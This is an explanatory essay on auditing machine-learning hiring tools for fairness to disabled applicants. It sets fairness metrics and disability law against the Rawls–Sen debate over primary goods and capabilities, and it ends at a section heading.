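# Auditing Machine Learning for Fairness to Disabled People: Can Capability Measures Avoid the Faults of Rawls's Index?

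## What a fairness audit measures and how disability enters it

A fairness audit examines a machine learning system to establish whether it treats groups of people justly. The auditor usually compares how often the system favours members of two or more groups, or how often it is wrong about them. Disability is harder to fit into this procedure than race or sex. The word covers conditions as different as deafness, epilepsy and depression, and scholars disagree about what it means. Much of the disadvantage that disabled people face also comes from how people design tests, buildings and jobs.

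In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared people's positions in society by their shares of certain all-purpose goods, such as income and rights. The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1979 that equal shares can leave a disabled person worse off, because she may be able to do less with them. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) applied that objection to the statistics fairness auditors rely on.

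### Who audits, and for whom

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance. They sort auditors by who appoints them. Internal auditors work for the organisation being audited. External auditors are independent but hired by the organisation, typically under a contract that sets the scope of their work. Third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, have no such contract and can examine anything they can get access to.

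New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires external audits of automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. An employer must have had the tool audited within the past year and must post a summary of the results. According to DCWP's *AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, the business that uses or develops the tool cannot conduct the audit. The auditor must at a minimum compare outcomes across categories of sex, of race and ethnicity, and of the two combined, according to DCWP's *AEDT FAQ*. This minimum does not include disability, so an employer can meet it without publishing any figures about disabled applicants. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller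 found the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, so even the minimum may go unenforced.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least "black-box" access, which lets them submit inputs of their own choosing and observe the outputs without looking inside the system. That may be most of the access an auditor needs to compare two groups. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups. They then trained neural networks to estimate the gap from 4 to 100 queries, with varying degrees of access to the classifier's internals. Extra queries and larger estimating networks improved the estimates more than extra access did. This is encouraging for outside auditors, but each classifier took group membership as one of its inputs, so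 the simulated auditor always knew who belonged to which group. Auditors who want to compare disabled with non-disabled applicants often have no record of who is disabled.

### A hiring platform

Suppose a hiring platform screens job applicants for employers. Each applicant uploads a CV and takes a timed online test. A model computes a score from the answers and the time taken. The platform sends everyone above a cut-off to the employer for interview and doesn't contact the rest again.

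The test works badly with screen readers, the software blind people use to hear the contents of a screen or read them in braille. A blind applicant may know every answer and still lose minutes looking for the submit button.

The platform is invented, but it follows a case that Lundgard describes. Lundgard notes that getting around a website can take longer with a screen reader than without one, but that screen reader users can read text much faster than people who read by eye. So a slow time on this test is poor evidence that someone works slowly. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, makes the more general point that an assessment can predict well on average and still screen out a disabled person for reasons unrelated to the job.

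### The confusion matrix and the measures drawn from it

For each applicant an auditor needs two facts. One is what the platform did. The other is the *label*, the recorded outcome against which the auditor judges the model's prediction, here "qualified" or "not qualified". Crossing them gives a table with four cells, known as a confusion matrix:

| | Platform selects | Platform rejects |
|---|---|---|
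| Label: qualified | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Label: not qualified | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The auditor counts the applicants in each cell and draws up a separate table for each group. (The name is not quite standard. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, use it for a table that crosses group with outcome and leaves the label out, which is enough for selection rates but not for the error rates below.)

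The **selection rate** is the share of a group's applicants whom the platform selects:

selection rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

Comparing it across groups protects each group's overall access to interviews, whatever the labels may be.

The **true positive rate** is the share of qualified applicants whom the platform selects:

true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

Comparing this rate protects qualified people from wrongful rejection at a higher rate than their equals in another group.

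The **false positive rate** is the share of unqualified applicants who get through anyway:

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Here the comparison protects people against a system that gives another group the benefit of the doubt more often than their own.

Two further measures combine these rates. The **disparate-impact ratio** divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group:

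disparate-impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

Comparing groups' selection rates protects a group against a procedure that looks neutral but in practice shuts its members out. Auditors usually compare the ratio of these rates with a threshold of 0.8, which comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US federal regulations. Under the rule, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), enforcement agencies will "generally" treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. But a smaller difference can still count against an employer, and a larger one may not if the numbers are too small to be statistically significant. The regulation also refers only to race, sex and ethnic group. Feldman and colleagues turned the threshold into a formal definition of disparate impact, with the majority group's rate as the divisor, and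 much computer science research has since used some version of it.

**Equalised odds** comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For groups A and B it requires both of these equalities:

true positive rate of A = true positive rate of B

false positive rate of A = false positive rate of B

It requires that people with the same label have the same chances whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker requirement, equal opportunity, which keeps only the first line. Auditors often report it as a difference, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate minus the advantaged group's, as *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) does.

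Why have both kinds of measure? Hardt and colleagues point out that an employer could equalise selection rates by accepting the qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages matched. Equalised odds forbids this. But the two requirements can pull apart, and a little algebra shows when. Write *q* for the share of a group whose label is "qualified". Then

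selection rate = *q* × true positive rate + (1 − *q*) × false positive rate

If two groups both have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, equalised odds holds exactly. But if *q* is 0.5 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, their selection rates are 0.45 and 0.31, and the disparate-impact ratio is about 0.69, well under the four-fifths threshold. Binns (2017) notes in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that several plausible fairness measures conflict in this way except in rare and contrived circumstances, so somebody must choose among them before the technical work begins.

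The result in the example depends on *q*. The second group may contain fewer people who can do the job, or somebody may have assessed its members badly. If the platform's labels came from an earlier test that also worked badly with screen readers, many capable blind applicants would carry the label "not qualified", and the platform could reject them all and still satisfy equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this sort of limit. They call their criterion "oblivious" because an auditor can check it from the joint statistics of label, group and prediction alone, without knowing what the other variables mean. They also prove that situations with different underlying causes, which might call for different verdicts on fairness, can produce identical statistics.

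### Models of disability

An auditor has to decide who counts as disabled before filling in a confusion matrix for disabled applicants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* (2011), most official definitions of disability combine a bodily or mental characteristic that people regard as an *impairment* with some personal or social limitation that goes with it. People dispute how the impairment and the limitation are related, and the positions they take are called "models" of disability.

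On the **medical model**, the limitation results mainly or wholly from the impairment. For example, on this view, a person cannot enter a building because she cannot walk. The natural response is treatment, or compensation if treatment fails. Few scholars defend this model outright, but many professionals adopt it without much thought.

On the **social model**, the limitation arises from the interaction between a person and her surroundings. A wheelchair user, for example, cannot enter a building because its owner put in steps. The strongest statement of the model came in 1976 from the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British campaigning group, which blamed "contemporary social organization" alone. Critics reply that pain and exhaustion would remain even in the best-designed society, and most supporters of the model now accept that impairment contributes to the limitation.

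The social model has two main versions. Supporters of the **minority-group model** hold that disabled people suffer chiefly from stigma and discrimination, much as racial minorities do, and seek a remedy in civil rights law. Supporters of the **human variation model** put more weight on the mismatch, often unintended, between many people's bodies and surroundings designed for the average body, and they want those surroundings rebuilt.

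When a blind applicant runs out of time on the platform's test, an auditor who uses the medical model will attribute the low score to her blindness. The score may then seem regrettable but accurate, and any remedy will be directed at her, perhaps bonus points or training. An auditor who uses the minority-group model will compare the selection rate of blind applicants with everyone else's. Standard group metrics suit this model best. On the human variation model, the fault is a mismatch between the web page and her way of reading it. That mismatch would exist even if she were the only blind person ever to apply and there were no selection rate worth computing.

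The choice of model also changes whom the auditor counts as disabled. Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022) give two cases in *Definition drives design*. A person diagnosed with chronic pain may meet the medical criteria for disability but face few restrictions in daily life with the right medication and support. Another person has severe arthritis and struggles badly in jobs that require a lot of movement, but has no diagnosis that satisfies the official definition. An auditor using the medical model counts the first person as disabled and leaves out the second, while an auditor using the social model might do the reverse. Every rate in the previous section is a fraction of some group, so moving people in or out of that group can change the audit's result even when the platform stays the same.

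A disadvantage with a social cause is not always an injustice, and the cause does not dictate the remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) gives the example of an employer who buys communications technology that blind or deaf staff cannot use. The purchase may not be unjust if no alternative exists, but it might well be unjust to turn down a modestly priced accessibility upgrade, or never to work on accessible software at all. For the hiring platform, then, the cost of a test compatible with screen readers matters a great deal, and selection rates do not include it.

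Much current law and scholarship takes a middle position, that disability is the restriction a person faces when an impairment interacts with surroundings, rules and attitudes. This is also the most useful position for an auditor. The World Health Organization adopted a definition of this kind in 2001, in its International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF).

### A ticket for a station without a ramp

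A case that Lundgard mentions briefly can introduce the vocabulary of the dispute between Rawls and Sen. Two commuters earn the same wage, have the same legal right to travel, and each buy a train ticket. One uses a wheelchair, and the only way to the trains is up a flight of stairs.

**Primary goods** are Rawls's all-purpose means: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Philosophers who measure advantage by such holdings are called resourcists. A resourcist who compared the two commuters' wages, rights and tickets would judge them equally well off. To say who is worse off overall, resourcists may also need an *index*, a rule that combines several goods or scores into one number to rank people.

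A **capability** is a person's real opportunity to do or be something of value, in this case to get to work by train. The term does not refer here to what an AI model can do. Only the first commuter has this capability. Opportunities that exist only on paper do not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains that a person must have everything she needs to do the thing if she wishes to.

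An **achieved functioning** is something a person actually does or is. If the first commuter leaves her ticket at home and cycles to work, she still has the capability of going by train, but travelling by train is not one of her achieved functionings. The wheelchair user does not travel by train either, so a passenger count would show no difference between them. This makes capability harder to measure than goods or behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes capability as needing more information to assess, because the assessor has to find out what people could have chosen as well as what they did. An auditor of the hiring platform has the same problem. The server logs record who finished the test, but not whether an applicant who gave up was unable to use the page or had lost interest.

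A **conversion factor** is a personal, social or environmental condition that affects how much capability a person gets from a resource. The commuter's inability to climb stairs is a personal factor, the missing ramp is an environmental one, and a rule forbidding staff to help passengers up the stairs would be a social one. The railway company could give her the capability by building a ramp, even if her income stayed the same, but not by giving her more tickets.

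The word "functioning" has two meanings that are easily confused. In health statistics it refers to how well a person sees, walks, remembers and so on, and functioning data are medical and survey records of difficulty in doing these things. The F in ICF has this meaning. A blind lawyer with a full caseload might appear in functioning data as having the highest level of difficulty in seeing, while a capability theorist would list practising law among her achieved functionings. Lundgard uses both meanings, writing of "physiological and psychological functioning" in one place and of functionings as states of being and doing in another. An auditor who treats a survey score as evidence of what people have achieved, or could achieve, has confused the two meanings.

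Lundgard imagines a hiring platform that tries to be fair by sending more tests to disabled candidates than to others. Anyone could verify the numbers, and they would look generous. But much like the ticket, the test is of no use to a blind candidate who cannot use the page.

Lundgard uses the case to identify two demands on a measure of justice. *Sensitivity* means that the measure responds to differences between people and their circumstances. (In statistics, the word means the true positive rate.) *Publicity* means that anyone can understand the measure and check it. Lundgard argues that the usual fairness metrics have publicity but lack sensitivity. Capability measures, in Lundgard's view, are sensitive, but they need several values instead of one, and rankings based on several values can be unclear. In a table comparing the approaches, the entry for whether capability measures achieve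 publicity is "Yes?".

Capability theorists object that Rawls's index measures what people receive but not what they can do with it. Do the measures that auditors use to check machine learning systems for fairness to disabled people have the same fault? And can an auditor build a capability measure that avoids this fault and that other people can still understand and check?

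## Why Rawls's index is said to fail disabled people, and whether fairness metrics share the fault

Rawls needed an index because one of his principles of justice requires a society to do the best it can for its worst-off members, which it can't do without a way to identify them. Critics say his index fails disabled people. They give several reasons, not all of which apply to the metrics that fairness auditors use.

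### How income came to stand for advantage

Rawls's *difference principle* allows economic inequalities only if they do as much as possible for the worst-off. An official who applies it has to compare people within one society and also across possible arrangements. For example, the official must judge whether the poorest people under one tax system would be better off than the poorest people under another.

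Ranking people by how well off they are is harder when several goods matter than when only one does. Suppose Ann earns £30,000 and has no authority at work, while Ben earns £20,000 and runs a department. A list of their goods doesn't show who is worse off, so the ranking is only partial until somebody decides how much authority makes up for £10,000. Martha Nussbaum, a leading capability theorist, argues that Rawls avoids this difficulty by ranking people on income and wealth alone. If he used several goods, she says, nobody could tell who was worst off, and the case for the difference principle would be in jeopardy. Lundgard, who reports her argument, adds that the resourcist Thomas Pogge agrees with her on this point and thinks the ranking must also show how far apart people are.

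In *Sen's Capability Critique*, Lowry explains why Rawls's index uses income and wealth. Rawls ranks the difference principle last, after equal basic liberties, a guarantee that wealth does not decide who succeeds in politics, and fair equality of opportunity, which means that success at school and work should depend on talent and dedication. The difference principle therefore covers the value of people's freedom in the rest of their lives, such as the freedom to travel or to spend an evening with friends. To measure how well people's private lives are going, a government would have to decide which ways of living are good, and its list would probably favour the dominant group's ideas. Money avoids this problem because people can use it for almost anything.

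Rawls infers people's freedom from their money by assuming that all citizens have physical needs and psychological capacities "within the normal range", so that a given income does as much for one person as for another. This assumption fails for the two commuters at the station without a ramp, who earn the same wage, though only one can get to work by train.

### Sen's objection

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagines dividing income between a disabled man and a "pleasure-wizard", who gets twice as much satisfaction from any given income. Utilitarians want the largest total satisfaction, so they would give the disabled man the smaller share. People who want everyone to be equally satisfied would give him the larger share. The difference principle gives him neither more nor less because of his disability, since it compares people only by their primary goods.

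Sen then supposes that the man is cheerful by temperament, or has learned to expect little from life, and is therefore as satisfied as everybody else. Now nobody can support his claim to help by pointing to low satisfaction, and he isn't short of primary goods either. If he still has a claim, Sen's explanation is that he cannot move about. Sen calls the ability to move about a *basic capability*. Other examples are being able to meet one's nutritional needs and to take part in the life of the community.

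The argument relies on the judgement that a contented man with an average income can still have a claim on others. Sen's more general complaint, which doesn't depend on disability, is that Rawls treats goods as if they were advantage itself, when advantage is a relation between goods and the person who has them. Sen calls this mistake "fetishism". People's needs vary with their health, the climate, their working conditions and even the size of their bodies. Sen allows that an index of primary goods might work quite well if everyone were very similar.

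To justify setting disability aside, Rawls wrote that hard cases can "distract our moral perception" by making us think of people distant from us, whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen answers that leaving such cases out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake.

### People outside the agreement

Rawls's picture of the normal citizen causes another difficulty. He justifies his principles by asking what people would agree to if they did not know what position in society they would occupy, an imaginary situation he calls the *original position*. The parties to the agreement do know, however, that every member of the society will cooperate fully over an adult lifetime. Rawls stipulated this, and he took it to exclude people with severe and permanent disabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the parties therefore have no selfish reason to pay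 for an accessible society. They even have some reason not to, since the cost would fall on the people they do represent. Rawls left disabled people's needs to a later stage, when legislators make laws under the principles the parties have already chosen.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several attempts to repair this part of the theory. Cynthia Stark would drop the requirement of full cooperation at the second stage, when the parties settle a constitution. Henry Richardson would drop it from the start, because he thinks Rawls's arguments don't essentially depend on everyone being able to give something back. Nussbaum concedes that Richardson's version largely removes the exclusion, but she replies that it is no longer a contract between people of roughly equal powers. For anyone who wants a standard of justice that covers disabled people, Richardson's version is an improvement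 whether or not it still counts as a social contract. Adam Cureton defends Rawls's theory unchanged, arguing that leaving people out of an idealised model doesn't make their claims less urgent.

### Four faults

Nussbaum and another capability theorist, Elizabeth Anderson, also object to the measure itself. According to Lundgard, Nussbaum holds that a just society owes people several kinds of things, and that no single quantity can represent them all. Anderson points to injustices in how people treat one another, such as segregation and stigma. An employer who dislikes having disabled colleagues wrongs them, and a larger income would not correct that.

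All these objections fall under the general charge that Rawls's index is insensitive to disability, but they concern four separate faults. An auditor can check any measure for each one.

| Fault | Where critics find it in Rawls | What an auditor can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring conversion | Equal incomes stand for equal freedom | Does the figure show what people can do with what they receive? |
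| Leaving people out of the standard | The parties represent nobody with a severe and permanent disability | Were disabled people in the population for whom somebody set the standard? |
| Collapsing plural goods | The difference principle needs one complete ranking | Can plenty of one thing hide the lack of another? |
| Taking typical bodies as the norm | Citizens' needs and capacities fall within a "normal range" | Whose way of reading, moving or working did the designers have in mind? |

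Anderson's complaint falls mostly under the fault of ignoring conversion. Prejudice is a social conversion factor, because it reduces what a disabled applicant can do with her qualifications.

A measure can have one of these faults without the others. If an official published a separate figure for each of Rawls's goods, without combining them, the figures would still not reflect a missing ramp. An official could also find out exactly what each person is able to do but then average each person's results, so that a woman who could do everything except leave her house might score near the top.

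Leaving people out and taking typical bodies as the norm are easier to confuse. Suppose the designers of the hiring platform's timed test include blind people in the trials, then set the time limit slightly above the average time. They have left nobody out, but most people in the trials can see, so the average and the limit based on it suit people who read by eye.

Capability theorists can make this mistake as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nussbaum's early accounts treated using the five senses as necessary for human flourishing. On that view, a deaf woman falls short of flourishing however well her life is going. More recent versions require broader abilities, such as getting from place to place, which a wheelchair and a lift can provide as well as legs can.

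### What resourcists can reply

In Rawls's theory, jobs come under fair equality of opportunity rather than the difference principle. Lowry explains that to check whether a society has achieved fair equality of opportunity, a government would collect figures on graduation, unemployment and leadership positions, and look for patterns of success that talent and dedication can't account for. These figures record what people manage to do. Lowry therefore thinks that in school, work and politics, Rawls is already concerned with capabilities, which he calls the value of people's liberties.

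This reply is a good but partial answer to the charge of ignoring conversion. A blind applicant who can't use a web page would have a complaint under the opportunity principle before anybody compared incomes. The reply helps less with private life. In Lowry's example, a wheelchair user could pay the $60 fee for a recreational basketball league and still be unable to get into the community centre. Rawls gives her no ground for complaint, because the basketball matters only to her social and personal life. The reply also doesn't address the use of typical bodies as the norm. Somebody has to measure talent, and if the measure is speed on a badly built web page, the blind applicant's failure will look like a fair result.

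One reply is that legislators can compensate disabled people at a later stage by paying benefits, which will make up for some of what they lose through poor conversion. But Lundgard notes that the accommodation a person needs may cost more than the benefit, or an employer may refuse it as unreasonable. Paying a person benefits also doesn't add a ramp to a station that someone else owns. Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that disabled people were left out, since the legislators work under principles that the parties chose without considering disabled people.

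Pogge offers a more ambitious defence in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, complaining that capability theorists often argue against a weak form of resourcism that counts only income. A better form can also count public safety, clean air and the cost of living where the jobs are. Someone whose best option is selling fast food in Alaska for $910 a month is worse off than someone doing the same work in San Diego for $900, because warm clothes and heating cost more than the extra $10. Resourcists can subtract those costs, though Pogge admits that in practice they have given such differences too little attention.

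Pogge argues that resourcists must choose and weight resources according to the full range of human needs and endowments. If a city's traffic signals use only lights, the city treats blind pedestrians worse than others, and it might make up for this by giving them free guide dogs. Justice may not require the dogs if the signals also make a sound.

This directly addresses the fault of taking typical bodies as the norm. It also partly addresses the conversion problem, wherever the obstacle comes from arrangements that suit other people. But to know that silent signals treat blind pedestrians worse, the city has to find out that blind pedestrians can't use them. A resourcist who wants that information is using much of the capability theorist's approach.

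Pogge does not think justice requires a society to make up for natural differences for which it is not responsible. Blind people may still get around less well than sighted people once the signals make a sound, and he thinks this need not be unjust. Someone who converts resources badly can say that her low capability is not her fault. But someone who converts them well can say the same about his high capability, and ask why he should have less income because of it. Each complaint assumes the measure it is meant to support. Pogge is right about this, so Sen's example shows what Rawls's index omits but does not prove that justice requires a society to measure it.

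Rawls himself can't easily avoid the objection this way. He says the parties in the original position want the people they represent to succeed in their aims. Pogge observes that success depends on health and energy as well as income, so the parties would choose a principle that gives more resources to people with poorer natural endowments. Pogge avoids this conclusion only by rejecting the original position.

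A resource view also helps auditors distinguish disadvantage caused by wrongdoing from disadvantage caused by illness. A low capability score doesn't show which of these was the cause, and Pogge quotes a later book in which Sen accepts that a theory of justice can't ignore the difference. An employer, for example, is answerable for an unusable test in a way that it isn't for an applicant's migraine.

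Pogge also worries that offering people more resources because they convert them badly stigmatises them as deficient. Anderson shares the worry, although she favours capabilities. Linda Barclay replies that one need only say that some traits suit a particular environment less well than others (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out both positions). For example, a screen reader works poorly with a badly built web page, but this doesn't imply that its user is inferior. The stigma objection is a warning that correcting for conversion may bring back typical bodies as the norm, by grading people according to what they lack. It doesn't answer any of the four charges against Rawls.

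Lundgard reports that Erin Kelly thinks the two sides are not very far apart. Sen's description of the interest in basic capabilities as a natural extension of Rawls's interest in primary goods supports her view. If Kelly is right, the disagreement over conversion is smaller than it looks, but this doesn't affect the questions of who took part in the agreement or how to combine several goods.

### Sensitivity against publicity

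Resourcists defend the single ranking by appealing to publicity. Pogge thinks the main question is which approach can supply the best public criterion, and he argues that neither Sen nor Nussbaum has shown that the capability approach can.

Lundgard gives two reasons why a sensitive measure may not be public. It needs a great deal of information about people's bodies and circumstances, which is expensive to collect and which they may want to keep private. It also varies with the person and the setting, which makes comparisons between people unclear. Income has neither problem, so resourcists can argue that plural goods must be collapsed to give citizens a standard they can use. This justifies the loss of information but doesn't prevent it, so a person who lacks something essential may still look well off.

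Lundgard reports two answers from capability theorists. Richard Arneson would accept a looser standard of publicity where a strict one gets in the way of improving people's lives. Others would have the people affected choose the capabilities democratically. This would make the choice of measure public, but it would not by itself let an outsider check the scores, which still depend on private information.

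Capabilities do not solve the problem of ranking either. Sen said in 1979 that combining basic capabilities into an index was a serious problem, in many ways comparable to the one Rawls faced, and that the weights would depend on the culture. A capability theorist who wants a complete ranking will also have to reduce plural goods to a single measure.

But she may not want a single ranking. A theory of justice needs a measure of what to compare and a rule for how people should stand on that measure. Rawls's rule, the difference principle, requires a complete ranking. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and theories of justice* notes that Nussbaum and Anderson use a different rule, under which everyone should reach a sufficient level. An official can check each capability against its own threshold without asking who is worst off overall. This seems the best answer to the demand for a single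 ranking, although people will still disagree about where to put the thresholds.

### Do fairness metrics resemble primary goods?

Lundgard points out that computer scientists usually combine a measure and a rule under the name "fairness metric". Equal accuracy, for example, has accuracy as its measure and equality as its rule. Equalised odds applies the same rule to true and false positive rates. The four-fifths threshold is a rule for selection rates. Lundgard's criticism is aimed at the measures.

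Lundgard finds that both resources and the measures used in machine learning can take the form of a single number and record only a means to something people value. The criticism depends on these two characteristics, which Lundgard uses to explain why the measures are public but insensitive. Lundgard also compares the measures with capabilities and with welfare, meaning how satisfied people are.

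| Measure | Can it be a single number? | Does it record only a means? | Sensitive? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Machine learning measures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capabilities | No | No | Yes | Yes? |
| Welfare | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The question mark is Lundgard's own, because capability measures may be public in theory but not in practice.

Lundgard argues that the top two rows are similar but not equivalent. Primary goods include rights and opportunities, while a typical fairness metric is much narrower and closer to income alone. Lundgard infers that objections to the broad measure should apply more strongly to the narrow ones. It is also unclear whether an error rate is a resource at all. Researchers write of "allocating" accuracy to groups, but nobody can own or spend a false negative rate, and Lundgard leaves the question open.

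The comparison between fairness metrics and Rawls's index is weaker where it concerns their use of a single number. Rawls's index combines several goods, so a high score on one can cancel a low score on another. A selection rate avoids this problem because it counts only one thing, though it also leaves a great deal out. Equalised odds isn't a single number, since it keeps two rates separate. The danger of cancelling arises when an auditor merges several metrics into an overall fairness score, or when the platform merges several abilities into one test mark.

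Pogge remarks that being able to move about is mostly useful for other things, so many capabilities are also means. The test is whether people can reliably use what is counted to get what they want. For example, being selected for interview is poor evidence of opportunity for a wheelchair user if the interview room can only be reached by stairs.

Group metrics and capabilities are also connected in a way that Lundgard's table obscures. Lowry suggests that a society should look at what people achieve, because nobody can observe the options they turned down. If a social group is overrepresented among people who don't achieve something valuable, this suggests an obstacle that affects the group. An auditor makes the same kind of comparison with selection rates. So the arithmetic of a fairness metric can provide evidence about capability, if the auditor applies it to something worth being able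 to do.

### The application test

Lundgard's example of a platform that sends extra tests to disabled candidates shows that an audit's result depends heavily on what the auditor counts. Suppose the invented hiring platform adopts this policy and has 1,000 sighted candidates and 100 blind ones. It sends the test to 500 sighted candidates and 80 blind ones. The test page works badly with screen readers, so only 8 blind candidates score above the cut-off, compared with 200 sighted candidates.

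| | Sighted candidates | Blind candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Share who receive the test | 500 / 1,000 = 0.50 | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| Share whom the platform selects | 200 / 1,000 = 0.20 | 8 / 100 = 0.08 |

An auditor who counted tests would conclude that blind candidates were doing very well, whereas counting selections would give a disparate-impact ratio of 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4, which is half the usual threshold. Lundgard's example is therefore a fair criticism of counting tests, but the standard metric clearly shows the disparity in the same case, provided the auditor knows which candidates are blind.

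The warning doesn't identify the barrier, though, and the platform can clear the warning without removing the barrier. It could lower the cut-off for blind candidates until 20 of them got through. The ratio of selection rates would then be 1, but the page would be just as hard to use. The platform would also be choosing among blind candidates largely by how well each had coped with the page. Like Rawls's index, selection rates therefore have the fault of ignoring conversion. Lundgard proposes instead that a system's users help choose the capabilities by which to judge it. In this case, those might include being able to complete the test and to reach a human recruiter.

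Two of the other faults depend on how people use a metric. A selection rate can be calculated for disabled people, but an employer leaves them out by publishing rates only for sex, race and ethnicity. People make typical bodies the norm through how they define "qualified", for instance by taking the labels from an earlier test that suited sighted people.

### Predictive text and the difference principle

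Lundgard's other case has nothing to do with disability, but it involves Rawls's own principle. Phones suggest the next word as people type, and the suggestions are less accurate for African-American English than for Standard-American English, because the training data contains less of it. At a machine learning conference in 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues presented a way to reduce the gap. They treated accuracy as a resource and applied the difference principle to it, which for two groups of speakers amounts to this:

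choose the model with the highest value of min(accuracy for group A, accuracy for group B)

In an invented example, a model with accuracies of 0.30 and 0.50 for two groups of speakers would rank below one with accuracies of 0.38 and 0.42. The second model's lowest accuracy is higher, although the better-served group loses as much as the other gains.

According to Lundgard, higher accuracy could leave speakers of African-American English better or worse off. They might welcome it, since phones often mark their words as misspelled. Or they might find it insulting for a phone to imitate a way of speaking that some of them use to resist the dominant language.

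This is weaker evidence than the application test, where the barrier is plain. Lundgard shows that accuracy and benefit could diverge, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether they do. Lundgard also concedes that the fault may not lie with Rawls. Hashimoto and colleagues used the difference principle without the liberties and opportunities that should come before it, and they replaced the whole list of primary goods with accuracy. Rawls also meant his theory for a society's main institutions, not for a messaging app. Lundgard thinks a more faithful version might do better, and leaves open whether the theory itself is flawed.

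The case does contain a clear example of leaving people out of the standard. Hashimoto and colleagues had people try the models, but according to Lundgard these were anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The researchers didn't ask about the workers' backgrounds and told them to judge the suggestions as if they spoke one variety of English or the other, so the study can't show what actual speakers of African-American English would want.

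## Deciding what the audit must show under discrimination law

A hiring platform can select disabled and non-disabled applicants at equal rates and still break the law in how it treats one blind applicant. Some legal rules compare groups, as the usual fairness metrics do, but others protect a particular disabled person from a test she can't use, even if other disabled people did well on it. An auditor needs to know which rules apply before choosing what to measure.

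### Groups and individuals in American law

Under American civil rights law, an employer can be liable for the *disparate impact* of a neutral-looking practice even if it didn't mean to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it, though the defence may fail if a less harmful practice would have worked as well. Selection rates are the obvious evidence in such a case.

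The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) allows claims of this kind, but it also contains rules about individuals. It forbids tests and other criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability", or a class of such people, unless the employer shows that the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because the rule covers "an individual", a blind applicant can complain that the platform's test screened her out, without having to show that blind people in general do badly on it. The employer then has to show that the job requires what the test measured.

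Another rule covers how employers choose and run tests. If an applicant's impairment affects her sensory, manual or speaking skills, her result must reflect the ability the employer wants to measure rather than the impairment. This does not apply when the test is meant to measure the impaired skill itself, such as an eyesight test for a pilot. On the hiring platform, a blind applicant's score depends partly on how she reads the page. The rule addresses the fault of taking typical bodies as the norm, but it covers only impairments that affect those skills, so an applicant with depression will usually have to rely on the screen-out rule.

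Employers must also make *reasonable accommodation* for the known limitations of a qualified applicant, unless this would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. The platform could offer a version of the test that works with screen readers, or the employer could arrange an interview instead. In capability terms, an accommodation changes a conversion factor, so the applicant can do more with the same test.

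Because of the word "known", applicants usually have to ask for accommodation. Someone who doesn't realise that the platform is timing her, or who fears the consequences of disclosing a disability, may never ask. Employers can't simply ask everyone about disability, because the ADA restricts such questions before a job offer.

### Why a good ratio cannot discharge an individual duty

Suppose the platform's results for one month look like this:

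| Applicants | Number | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Disabled, able to use the page easily | 90 | 19 | 0.21 |
| Blind, using a screen reader | 10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| All disabled | 100 | 19 | 0.19 |

The employer owes each blind applicant a test that measures her ability. The disparate-impact ratio for disabled applicants, 0.19 / 0.20 = 0.95, is close to parity, but it doesn't show that the employer has met this duty, because it also counts the success of applicants with other disabilities, such as diabetes.

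A separate selection rate for blind applicants would only hint at the fault here. Even if every blind applicant had the same 0.20 chance of selection as everyone else, the platform would select none of the ten about one time in nine (0.8 to the power of 10 is about 0.11), so a statistician couldn't rule out bad luck. If a single deafblind person applied, her group's selection rate could only be 0 or 1. An auditor who opens the page with a screen reader may find the fault in a few minutes.

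The Supreme Court rejected similar offsetting in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency made candidates for promotion pass a written test, and Black candidates passed at 68% of the rate of white candidates. The agency then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates and argued that this final result cleared it of discrimination. The Court held that the result was no defence against claims by the people the test had kept out. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Stanford University researchers found an AI hiring tool can pass a bias audit in the aggregate while systematically screening out Black applicants.

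### The four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb

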